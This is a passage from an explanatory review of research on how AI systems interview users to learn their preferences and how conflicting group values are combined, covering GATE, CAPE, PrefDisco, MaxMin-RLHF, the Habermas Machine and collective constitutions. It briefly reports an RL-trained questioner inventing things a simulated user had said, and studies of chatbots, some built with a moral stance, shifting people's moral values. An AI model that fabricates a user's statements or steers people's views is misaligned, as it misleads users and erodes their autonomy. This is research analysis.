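The preregistered experiment had 388 participants and three topics: which online articles people would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of being interviewed. On the articles topic, others labeled articles from an existing collection. The researchers measured how much the probability GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answers had risen by the end of the five minutes. They also used a second score that tracked this rise minute by minute, so methods that learned quickly scored higher.

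GATE beat the paragraph participants wrote in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-based score. (The paper reports ten settings, although three kinds of question on three topics make nine.) Yes-or-no questions were the most reliable kind, beating the paragraph on every topic. Participants also generally found answering yes-or-no questions or judging cases less demanding than writing a paragraph.

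The moral results are weaker. GATE's predictions about stealing bread were significantly better than predictions with no information about the person, but not significantly better than predictions from the paragraph the person wrote. With about 30 people per method, the study could have missed a real difference, but it doesn't establish that an interview reveals someone's moral views better than asking them to write those views down. The topic was also very narrow, and Li and colleagues call it very simplistic.

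The study shows why a written description can be incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who wrote paragraphs about stealing bread gave themselves 5.4 out of 7 for covering the important issues, then lowered the score to 4.8 after seeing the test cases. On the articles topic, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

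Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. For articles and email addresses, the methods that worked better on simulated people generally worked better on real ones too. For moral reasoning, the simulation didn't predict which methods would work. The simulated people in that task followed named theories, such as Kantian ethics, and real people probably don't follow a theory that closely when they reason about stealing bread.

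### Choosing a question by what it should reveal

GATE relies on GPT-4's judgment to find an informative question. When a system has a list of the kinds of user it might be talking to, it can calculate how informative a question is. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce the system's uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_a\left[H(z \mid a)\right], \qquad H(z) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

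Here $z$ is the kind of user, $p_k$ is the probability of kind $k$, and $a$ is the answer to question $q$. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits.

If the assistant is equally likely to be talking to the cyclist, the wheelchair user, the shopkeeper or the resident who objects to cameras, its uncertainty about which one is 2 bits.

| Question | Who would say yes | Gain if all answers are correct | Gain if 20% are wrong |
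|---|---|---|---|
| Should the city close more streets to cars? | Cyclist, wheelchair user | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Do enforcement cameras worry you? | Camera opponent | 0.81 bits | 0.21 bits |

Either answer to the question about streets leaves two people, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. A yes to the question about cameras identifies the camera opponent and leaves no uncertainty, but that happens one time in four. A no leaves three people, or 1.58 bits. The expected uncertainty is $0.75 \times 1.58 \approx 1.19$ bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

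Errors reduce both figures sharply. If a fifth of answers are wrong, a yes to the question about streets raises the probabilities of the cyclist and the wheelchair user to only 40 percent each and leaves the other two at 10 percent each. That leaves 1.72 bits of uncertainty. An even split is still better, but its advantage over a three-to-one split shrinks from 0.19 bits to about 0.07. This is consistent with the earlier limit on how much a few error-prone choices can reveal.

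The value of a question also changes during the conversation. If answers are reliable and the person says no to closing more streets, only the shopkeeper and the camera opponent remain, so asking about cameras provides a full bit of information. If the person says yes, the camera question provides none, and the assistant should ask about exemptions instead.

A system could take a shortcut and ask whichever question has the least predictable answer. This often works, but it can waste a question. Suppose half of every kind of resident would like the letter to begin with a personal story. The assistant can't predict the answer, but the answer won't help it tell the four residents apart, so the information gain is zero.

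The calculation also assigns no value to asking about a concern that is missing from the list. An open-ended question lets the camera opponent bring up cameras herself, which is a good reason to include at least one even when the formula scores other questions higher.

### Learning which preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on this kind of calculation for a "cold start", when the assistant has no history of the user. The method, CAPE, relies on correlations between preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

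1. The developer starts with complete preference profiles of other users. A profile lists the criteria that matter to someone, such as humor or technical terms, and how much of each they want on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. A small statistical model learns how the criteria go together. The version behind the main results uses Bayesian linear regression to predict each criterion from a user's answers about the others. It has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language models it competed against.
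3. For a new user and task, the system scores 15 relevant criteria by expected information gain or by how uncertain it is about the answer. It then picks a criterion to ask about, favoring those with high scores.
4. The system updates its estimates with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each possible kind of user by the chance that such a user would give this answer:

$$P(z \mid \text{all answers}) \propto P(\text{new answer} \mid z)\; P(z \mid \text{earlier answers})$$

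5. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes a response to fit.

In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. The system first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. It next asks the user who strongly likes it about humor, and the user who strongly dislikes it about formal definitions. It finds all three of each user's preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions asks both users the same five questions, and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

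The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users with questions from medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. In the table, a generic response scores 0 and a response written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| CollabLLM, trained for interactive conversation in general | 20 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
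| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| The average user's preferences, with no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Bose and colleagues emphasize the comparison with reinforcement learning, where CAPE leads by 80.8 to 68.5 on average. The baseline in the fourth row, which gives everyone the average user's preferences, is harder to beat. It scores 75.5 without asking any questions, so CAPE's five questions add only about five points. On the social and common-sense questions, CAPE needed one question to beat what the reinforcement-learning model achieved with 15, but the average profile beat that model's five-question score without asking any.

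Reinforcement learning struggles here because it gets only one score at the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which questions helped. There are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions chosen from 15. The model trained this way asked a nearly fixed list of questions, and on the mathematics problems it asked every user the same ones. CAPE learns from profiles that give a separate answer for each criterion. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39 to 62 percent of the time.

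Choosing questions carefully mattered surprisingly little, though. CAPE scored only 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale when it picked questions at random than when it used the best selection rule. In another comparison, five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. Most of the benefit came from what the system inferred about other criteria from each answer, and a system that models how preferences go together can learn something from almost any question.

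Inferring preferences calls for more caution when they concern values. The criteria in these tests are mostly matters of taste, such as humor and formality, and a wrong guess about them does little harm. A similar system for political letters might learn that people who oppose closing streets usually oppose bus lanes too, and add opposition to bus lanes to a letter for someone who depends on the bus. Bose and colleagues warn that the learned correlations could spread social biases, and suggest letting users correct what the system infers.

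The simulated users were also more consistent than real people, as in the FSPO study. When the researchers used a simulated user that elaborated on every answer, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

### When asking makes the answer worse

CAPE's test questions and simulated users come from a benchmark in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) that tests whether ordinary language models can interview a user without special training. *PrefDisco* tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of questions, using 100 invented personas. For each problem, a persona cares about some of 20 to 25 possible attributes of a response, such as its use of analogies or how reassuring it is.

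Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after a chance to ask up to five questions, and with the full list of preferences. GPT-4.1 judged how well the response matched each preference. The overall score is

$$\sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the level of attribute $j$ that the persona wants, $g_j$ is the judge's score for response $r$ on that attribute, and the weights $w_j$ reflect the attribute's importance and sum to one. The researchers converted these scores to the same scale that CAPE uses, with 0 for a generic response and 100 for one written with the full list. If the generic response scores 3.0, the fully informed one 4.0 and the one after questions 2.8, the result is −20.

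In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29 percent), asking questions led to worse-matched responses than asking nothing. The paper's abstract describes this as 29 percent of personalization attempts, but each of the 210 figures is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that got worse responses could be higher or lower. The results ranged from −50.4 for o3 on logic problems to 40.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, where asking questions achieved only 40 percent of the possible improvement. The most negative figures may look worse than they are, because the scale exaggerates small losses when full information barely improves the response.

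In one of the paper's examples, the persona is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who needs help with a percentage problem and has 23 preferences about the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generic response already got full marks for depth and for clear steps, though it had no pictures or gardening analogies. When the model asked questions first, its response matched her preferences less well than the generic one.

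Such losses are likely because none of her preferences counts for more than 5.4 percent of the total. If a model learned about two of the most important ones and raised their scores from 1 to 5, it would gain about 0.43 points overall. It would lose the same amount if the rewritten response scored one point lower on eight other preferences of equal weight. Models asked only 1.48 questions on average, so they usually changed their response based on very little information.

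Models that asked more questions generally produced better-matched responses (correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved the match on social reasoning and worsened it in mathematics and science. Newer models weren't consistently better. On common-sense questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 24.4 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored −16.1.

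Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2 percent of problems correctly without any information about the user, 61.8 percent with the full list of preferences and 60.1 percent after asking questions. Two-thirds of the drop occurred even when the models didn't have to ask anything. Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics makes models rely on a few familiar ways of solving a problem, which may not suit the explanation a user wants. They did not test this directly.

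All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier. The users were simulated, and their preferences were about how to explain something rather than what position to take. The results show that a model can do harm by acting on one or two answers, but not how often this would happen on a moral or political question.

### Finding preferences that users don't mention

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models on preferences that a user has but doesn't volunteer. GPT-4o plays a user who answers truthfully but adds little, and another copy of GPT-4o acts as judge. Four smaller models are each tested as the assistant, which can ask at most ten questions. After each question, the assistant writes a full response, and the conversation ends successfully as soon as the judge decides that a response satisfies all the hidden preferences.

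In one example, the user asks for restaurants in Mumbai and doesn't mention that he avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisines, then about fine or casual dining, and then about dietary restrictions, the question that matters most. Qwen2.5-7B asks about details too early. It goes through cuisines, regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and doesn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

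The main result is that models succeeded between 32 and 98 percent of the time, though success rates for some individual combinations of model, topic and number of preferences ranged from 17 to 100 percent. The table gives success rates for GPT-4o-mini.

| Topic | One hidden preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 67% | 87% |
| Pet ownership | 87% | 73% | 70% |
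| Restaurants | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Shopping | 63% | 43% | 27% |

The topic matters at least as much as the number of preferences. But each topic had only ten users, so the unexpected rise for personal finance may be due to chance.

The scoring is generous because the assistant can submit up to ten responses and needs only one to pass. If each response had an independent 10 percent chance of passing by luck, 65 percent of conversations would end in success. Tsaknakis and colleagues don't compare the success rates with those of responses written before any questions, so the assistant may have succeeded in some conversations without learning much about the user's preferences. In the medical care conversations with one preference, GPT-4o-mini needed an average of only 1.8 questions.

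The judge, GPT-4o, was also unreliable. Three Claude models reviewed its work and found, by majority vote, that it had followed its instructions in 74 percent of conversations. It was still the best of the three judges the researchers tried, but an error rate that high makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

The researchers also had the models play Twenty Questions, which tests discovery without requiring them to personalize a response. Claude 3.5 Haiku identified 90 percent of fruits when it knew the answer was a fruit, but only 7 percent when it didn't. Similarly, an assistant that knows a user may have dietary restrictions has a much easier job than one that must first work out what kind of preference to look for. CAPE and the language models in its study had this kind of help from a list of criteria.

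The most common errors were forgetting or contradicting a preference that the assistant had already discovered, and following it only in part. Better questions wouldn't fix these errors, because they are failures to adapt to a preference rather than to find it.

In another experiment, on summarizing text, the assistant showed a draft along with each question, and the simulated user could comment on the draft instead of answering. Success rates rose from 64–80 percent to 80–100 percent in the cases tested. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this setup unrealistic because users rarely engage so actively. But it is often easier to say what's wrong with a draft than to describe what you want in advance. The shopkeeper, for example, might not think to mention her delivery times until she reads a draft letter with the wrong ones. The idea is therefore worth testing on people.

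People can also judge whether a system has understood them, which a simulated user can't do for them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes such judgments in an experiment with 450 people who made choices in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies. It tests whether written comments improve on what a model can infer from the choices alone. Participants compared the profiles that two models had inferred for them, each listing the five strongest influences in either direction, and rated the models' predictions about choices on which the two disagreed. Running the same experiment on dilemmas and movies allows a direct comparison between questions of value and taste, which few other studies offer.

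### How questions affect the people who answer them

An interview can change the views it is supposed to record. GATE's participants said its questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, particularly about email addresses and stealing bread. This is useful if a question reminds someone of a view they already hold. But if a resident has never thought about enforcement cameras, asking whether they worry her may make her start to worry.

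Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether GATE's interviews had shifted people's preferences by comparing people it had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph instead. The proportion who said yes to each test case was similar in the two groups, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

This is weak evidence. The researchers compared the groups on a chart, without a statistical test. On the moral topic, 91 people had an interview and 30 wrote a paragraph, so for a case that splits people evenly, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points. Writing a paragraph may also change someone's mind, and averages can be similar even when individuals moved in opposite directions.

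More recent studies measure the same people before and after a conversation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice about a dilemma and filled in a questionnaire about their value priorities. Some then discussed a second dilemma with a language model, typically for five messages, and answered the questionnaire again. Finally, everyone wrote advice on a third dilemma without AI and answered the questionnaire once more. The study reports a temporary shift toward "personal focus", meaning values concerned more with outcomes for oneself than for others.

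*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports longer-lasting effects. Participants rated how immoral certain events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and talked to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers contacted them again about two weeks later. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because changes in people's judgments of particular events could last longer than changes in their broad priorities.

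The influence can also be deliberate. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used models with a built-in moral stance. One experiment measured how far 300 American participants leaned toward following moral rules or toward producing the best outcome. Participants also answered questions about policies such as gun control, to test whether changes in their moral outlook carried over to their political views.

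These results don't show that neutral questions would have the same effect, because the people in *Deflecting the Value Compass* were discussing a dilemma with the model, and the models in *Morally Programmed LLMs* were arguing for a position. But the results are a good reason to record people's views before an interview as well as after it. GATE compared its predictions only with decisions that people made after the interview. If its questions had nudged people toward more predictable answers, its scores would have risen, and the method would have seemed better at learning what people already thought.

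## Experiments in combining a group's conflicting values

Better questions can help an assistant write a letter that reflects each resident's views, but the council that receives the letters still has to adopt one street plan. Developers have the same problem when they choose a model's default behavior for all its users. Even if they knew everyone's preferences exactly, they would need a rule for combining them, and reasonable rules can produce opposite results.

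### Average and max-min rules

Suppose 100 residents rate two plans from 0 to 1. Plan A closes many streets to cars. Plan B closes the same streets but exempts people who depend on a car.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 80 residents | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rating from the other 20 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 0.6 |

A rule that maximizes the average rating picks plan A. The max-min rule picks the plan whose lowest rating is highest, which is plan B. Philosophers associate this rule with John Rawls, who argued that a just society should give priority to its worst-off members.

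The average rule picks plan B only if more than a third of residents are in the second group. The max-min rule picks plan B even if that group has only one member, in which case 99 people each lose 0.3 so that one person can gain 0.6.

Both rules also assume that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the 20 residents rated plan A at 0.1, the max-min rule would still choose B, but the other 80 could make A win by claiming that B is worthless to them, which would reduce B's lowest rating to 0. A simple majority vote is harder to manipulate in this way. It chooses plan A by 80 votes to 20, but it ignores how much more the minority has at stake.

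### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min rule to training. They prove that a single reward model must serve some groups badly, and that their lower bound on the loss rises as a group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. Their alternative gives each group $u$ its own reward model $r_u$ and trains one language model to maximize

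$$\min_u \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with the lowest group reward in place of the pooled one. The method has three steps.

1. Assign each person to whichever reward model makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
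3. At each step of training the language model, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the model to raise that group's reward.

The method requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but it doesn't require group labels. The developer must set the number of groups. With two groups, the resident who objects to enforcement cameras is assigned to the closer one, though neither fits her well.

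In the first experiment, 80 percent of the preference data favored positive film reviews and 20 percent favored short ones. GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to write positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model. With the max-min rule, its reviews were both positive and short.

The second experiment used the 7B model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices and 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. For three pairs of groups, the table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

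| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last rows, where the minority does about 10 to 15 points better under max-min training. But they describe the max-min reward models as coming from an even mix of the two groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, max-min training leads by 0.8 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, none of these leads is convincing on its own, although all six favor max-min training.

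These experiments also avoid the hardest cases, in which some people must accept a worse result for others' benefit, as the 80 residents do under plan B. A short, positive review suits both groups, and max-min training improved on the original model for every group in the table. The results therefore support the method for cases where one answer can please everyone but pooled training has failed to find it.

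When the groups' interests conflict, the method can give a small group great weight because the objective doesn't include group size. A group of three people can steer training as long as its reward is the lowest. Its reward model would also be trained on very little data, so the low reward might be an error.

Deciding which group is worst off is also technically difficult, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one group doesn't change the predictions for that group, but it can make another group look worse off. A developer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them, and the recorded choices don't determine that scale.

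### Writing one statement for a divided group

A system can try to write a new option that more people accept, instead of choosing between existing ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator that drafts a statement for a small group to endorse. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people spent about 15 minutes discussing each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

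1. Each participant privately writes an opinion with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model trained for the task reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A personalized reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants then rate and rank the statements they receive, and the same rule picks the winner.
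5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine repeats the process with the critiques as extra input.
6. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, elects any statement that beats all the others head-to-head and prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. Because it uses rankings, nobody can gain influence by overstating how strongly they feel. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay that calls the voting rule "our" method, gives this as a reason for preferring rankings to the average and max-min rules that an earlier version of the system used.

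The Schulze method has the same drawback as a majority vote. With only plans A and B to choose from, it picks A, so any protection for the minority has to come from the critiques and from the language model writing a better compromise.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents in total, including those who supplied training data. The table lists the main tests.

| Test | Participants | Result |
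|---|---|---|
| Against human mediators | 439 people in 75 groups | Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure, three rounds of recruitment | 1,692 people in 349 groups | Participants preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time, and groups became less divided |
| Revision with and without the critiques | 245 people in 50 groups | Participants ranked statements that used the critiques higher |
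| Reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 people in 75 groups | Groups stayed as divided as before |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the first result doesn't show the machine outperforms professional mediators. The machine's statements were also about 20 percent longer, though participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. The third test is a useful control, since people might prefer a revised statement simply because they had put more work into it.

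The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to one more person joining the larger side in about one in five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

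The no-mediator test suggests that seeing other people's views was not enough to produce this change. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the machine may not have been essential, and working toward a shared text may matter more than who writes it.

### Agreement on a statement and representation of a disagreement

Suppose the three residents all endorse a statement that the city should have quieter streets and that everyone should be able to get where they need to go. The cyclist and the shopkeeper would still want opposite plans. Another statement might explain that the cyclist wants broad expansion, that the shopkeeper fears losing her deliveries, and that they haven't resolved the conflict. This represents the disagreement much better but gives the council no compromise to adopt.

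A high endorsement score for a group statement is not evidence that people now agree on the issue. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. They regard this "settled disagreement" as a legitimate outcome, and a group statement can include a range of opinions. This is a reasonable defense of the procedure.

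The researchers therefore also measured how much weight the statements gave to the minority. They turned each text into a list of numbers and found its position on a line running from "disagree" to "agree" on the question. They then estimated the weight $w$ in

$$s_{\text{statement}} = w\, s_{\text{minority}} + (1-w)\, s_{\text{majority}}$$

where $s$ is a position on that line. On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's position is 1 and the minority's is −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

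This is good evidence that the critiques had an effect and that the machine didn't simply repeat the majority's view. But a statement's position on a line can't show whether it contains the minority's reasons. A vague statement halfway between two opinions can get the same score as one that sets out both in detail. When 155 outside judges rated the texts, they found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view than the human mediators'. They found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarized the opinions fairly.

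People's own opinions also moved toward the majority overall. The original majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Good arguments may have persuaded people, or they may have felt pressure to conform, though writing in private should reduce that pressure.

### Scaling up, and what critics object to

To test the machine on a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. The results were similar to those of the earlier experiments. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, but opinion on Brexit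 did not change.

Every group used the same machine, so a bias in its statements could push all the groups in one direction. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned toward "agree" also shifted that way, and found no significant relationship. This makes an obvious bias less likely, but the estimated relationship was positive and the assembly was small, so a modest influence is still possible.

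*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the study, accepts the statistical findings but objects to treating deliberation mainly as a computation, and calls for AI that strengthens its human and relational side. Participants never spoke to one another, so they had little chance to build trust. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* concedes this loss, but replies that people can be candid more easily in private exchanges, and that a system open to far more people could include many who are affected by a decision but never get to take part in deliberating on it. Participants reported that they usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed toward a view. No one has yet tested whether an agreement lasts without personal trust between the people who made it.

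The machine also doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that plan A would close the road to the hospital, the statement may repeat the error. Tessler and colleagues recommend using the machine within a larger process that could include expert evidence and careful selection of participants.

The reward model can also introduce unfairness. If it wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to put their views into words, the simulated election counts their votes wrongly even though the voting rule treats everyone equally. The essay suggests showing people the machine's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. The real votes that follow offer some protection, but people can vote only for statements the machine shows them.

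The claim that the method could serve much larger groups is still speculative. A model may be able to read a thousand opinions at once, but the essay warns that maximizing endorsement among so many people could produce short, bland statements. It proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining those statements in further rounds. This would make each step easier to inspect, but it could lose the views of a minority spread across the tables. If 100 of the 1,000 residents object to enforcement cameras, there might be only one at each table. If the tables' statements leave out that objection, it would not reach the later rounds.

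### A short list of statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) present a system that condenses a population's opinions into a slate, a short list of statements, instead of one text that must serve everybody. Each statement expresses a whole viewpoint and represents an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, each represents 20 people.

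The slate has to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. When $n$ people are each assigned one of $k$ statements, a group of at least $n/k$ people is large enough to deserve a statement of its own. The slate fails the condition if everyone in such a group rates their assigned statement below a certain level and would rate the same alternative statement at that level or higher.

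The process relies on a language model to predict how a person would rate any statement and to write a statement that a given number of people would rate highly.

1. Look for the statement that does best by the least satisfied member of some group of $n/k$ people, and add it to the slate.
2. Assign it to the $n/k$ people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with everyone who remains until there are $k$ statements.

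If the language model performs both tasks perfectly, the process always meets the condition. Suppose a group of $n/k$ people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher, but all end up with statements they rate below 5. When the process first sets aside one of them, the whole group is still available, so it could choose that statement. Whatever statement it chooses must therefore get a rating of at least 5 from its least satisfied supporter. The person set aside would then rate their statement at 5 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

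This is a max-min rule within each block of people, and it prevents one person from deciding for the whole population. If plans A and B were the only possible statements, the 80 residents would receive four copies of A and the other 20 would receive B. In practice, the four statements could differ in their details or reasons.

Fish and colleagues also show when the process can work for a whole country. A language model can't read everyone's opinions at once, and in the worst case the process would need an exponential number of requests to handle this limit. But if people's preferences have enough structure, such as varying along a few dimensions, reading a random sample is enough to meet the condition with high probability. The sample size depends on the number of statements and the complexity of people's preferences, not on the size of the population.

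They tested the process on US opinion about abortion in August 2024. A sample of 100 people, balanced by gender and voting behavior in 2020, wrote about their views and rated five example statements. GPT-4o's predictions of these ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). It ordered 86.7 percent of pairs of ratings correctly. It did about as well when two different people had rated the same statement, so it was detecting differences between people, which many of the simulated users described earlier did not capture.

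The resulting slate had three clearly pro-choice statements and one pro-life statement. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had generated in a single step from all the opinions. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating.

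| | Full process | GPT-4o in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group whose members all rate one statement from the other slate at or above some level, and their assigned statements below it | 5 | 9 |

These ratings are stronger evidence than scores from a language-model judge because they come from people, including some whose opinions the system had never read. They are high partly because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, although the balanced assignment limits how much this can raise them. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74.

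The full process did slightly better than the single step on every measure. Both slates passed the available test of the guarantee, since a violation would need a group of 20 and the test found none. The test covers only the statements on the other slate, so it can't rule out a violation involving a statement that nobody wrote. For now, the full process's main advantage is that it aims to meet a condition people can use to challenge a slate. In high-stakes cases, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements and rejecting the slate if any of those statements reveals a violation.

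The five people in the last row of the table were all dissatisfied because they felt that a statement from the other slate, which called for criminalizing abortion in all cases, captured their view "exceptionally", and they rated their assigned statements lower. With five statements, the guarantee doesn't cover a group as small as five people out of 100. They would be guaranteed a statement only if the slate had 20. A slate also doesn't solve the council's problem, because it shows what residents think but doesn't choose a plan.

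### Turning public input into rules for a model

Two projects have asked the public how a model should behave by default. One, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution, with much of the feedback coming from a model instead of people. In this project, the principles come from the public. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, participants proposed guidelines and voted on them. The project's researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result.

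*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the resulting model performed as well as, or even better than, a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It also calls the process a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. If 80 percent of participants voted for a principle that favored plan A, the other 20 percent would have to live with it, however strongly they objected. A model can also perform well overall without following every principle that participants voted for, and *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular one.

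The other project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), concerns the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. All could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. Three of the responses reflected different opinions about the best way to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

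OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The average could be 80 percent even if a minority rarely agree with the Spec. The average also partly reflects the model that applied the Spec, since that model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

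OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's approach is harder to scale.

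OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the update changed the guidelines for generating political content. OpenAI made these changes to a document and did not ask the participants whether the new wording captured what they meant. The study therefore doesn't establish that the models' behavior moved closer to what those people wanted.

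OpenAI also chose the prompts, decided which proposals to adopt, and focused on preferences that participants shared. These choices are defensible, partly because participants gave their own preferences on specific prompts and might not have considered the risk that a permissive rule on political content would help someone run a mass persuasion campaign. But they leave the company to decide the most divisive questions. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that conflicts like these are a matter of governance. A system can pursue its stated objective perfectly and openly and still serve one group at another's expense. Technical design alone can't settle whose interests should count, so LaCroix calls for lasting institutions through which the people affected can contest and change those decisions.

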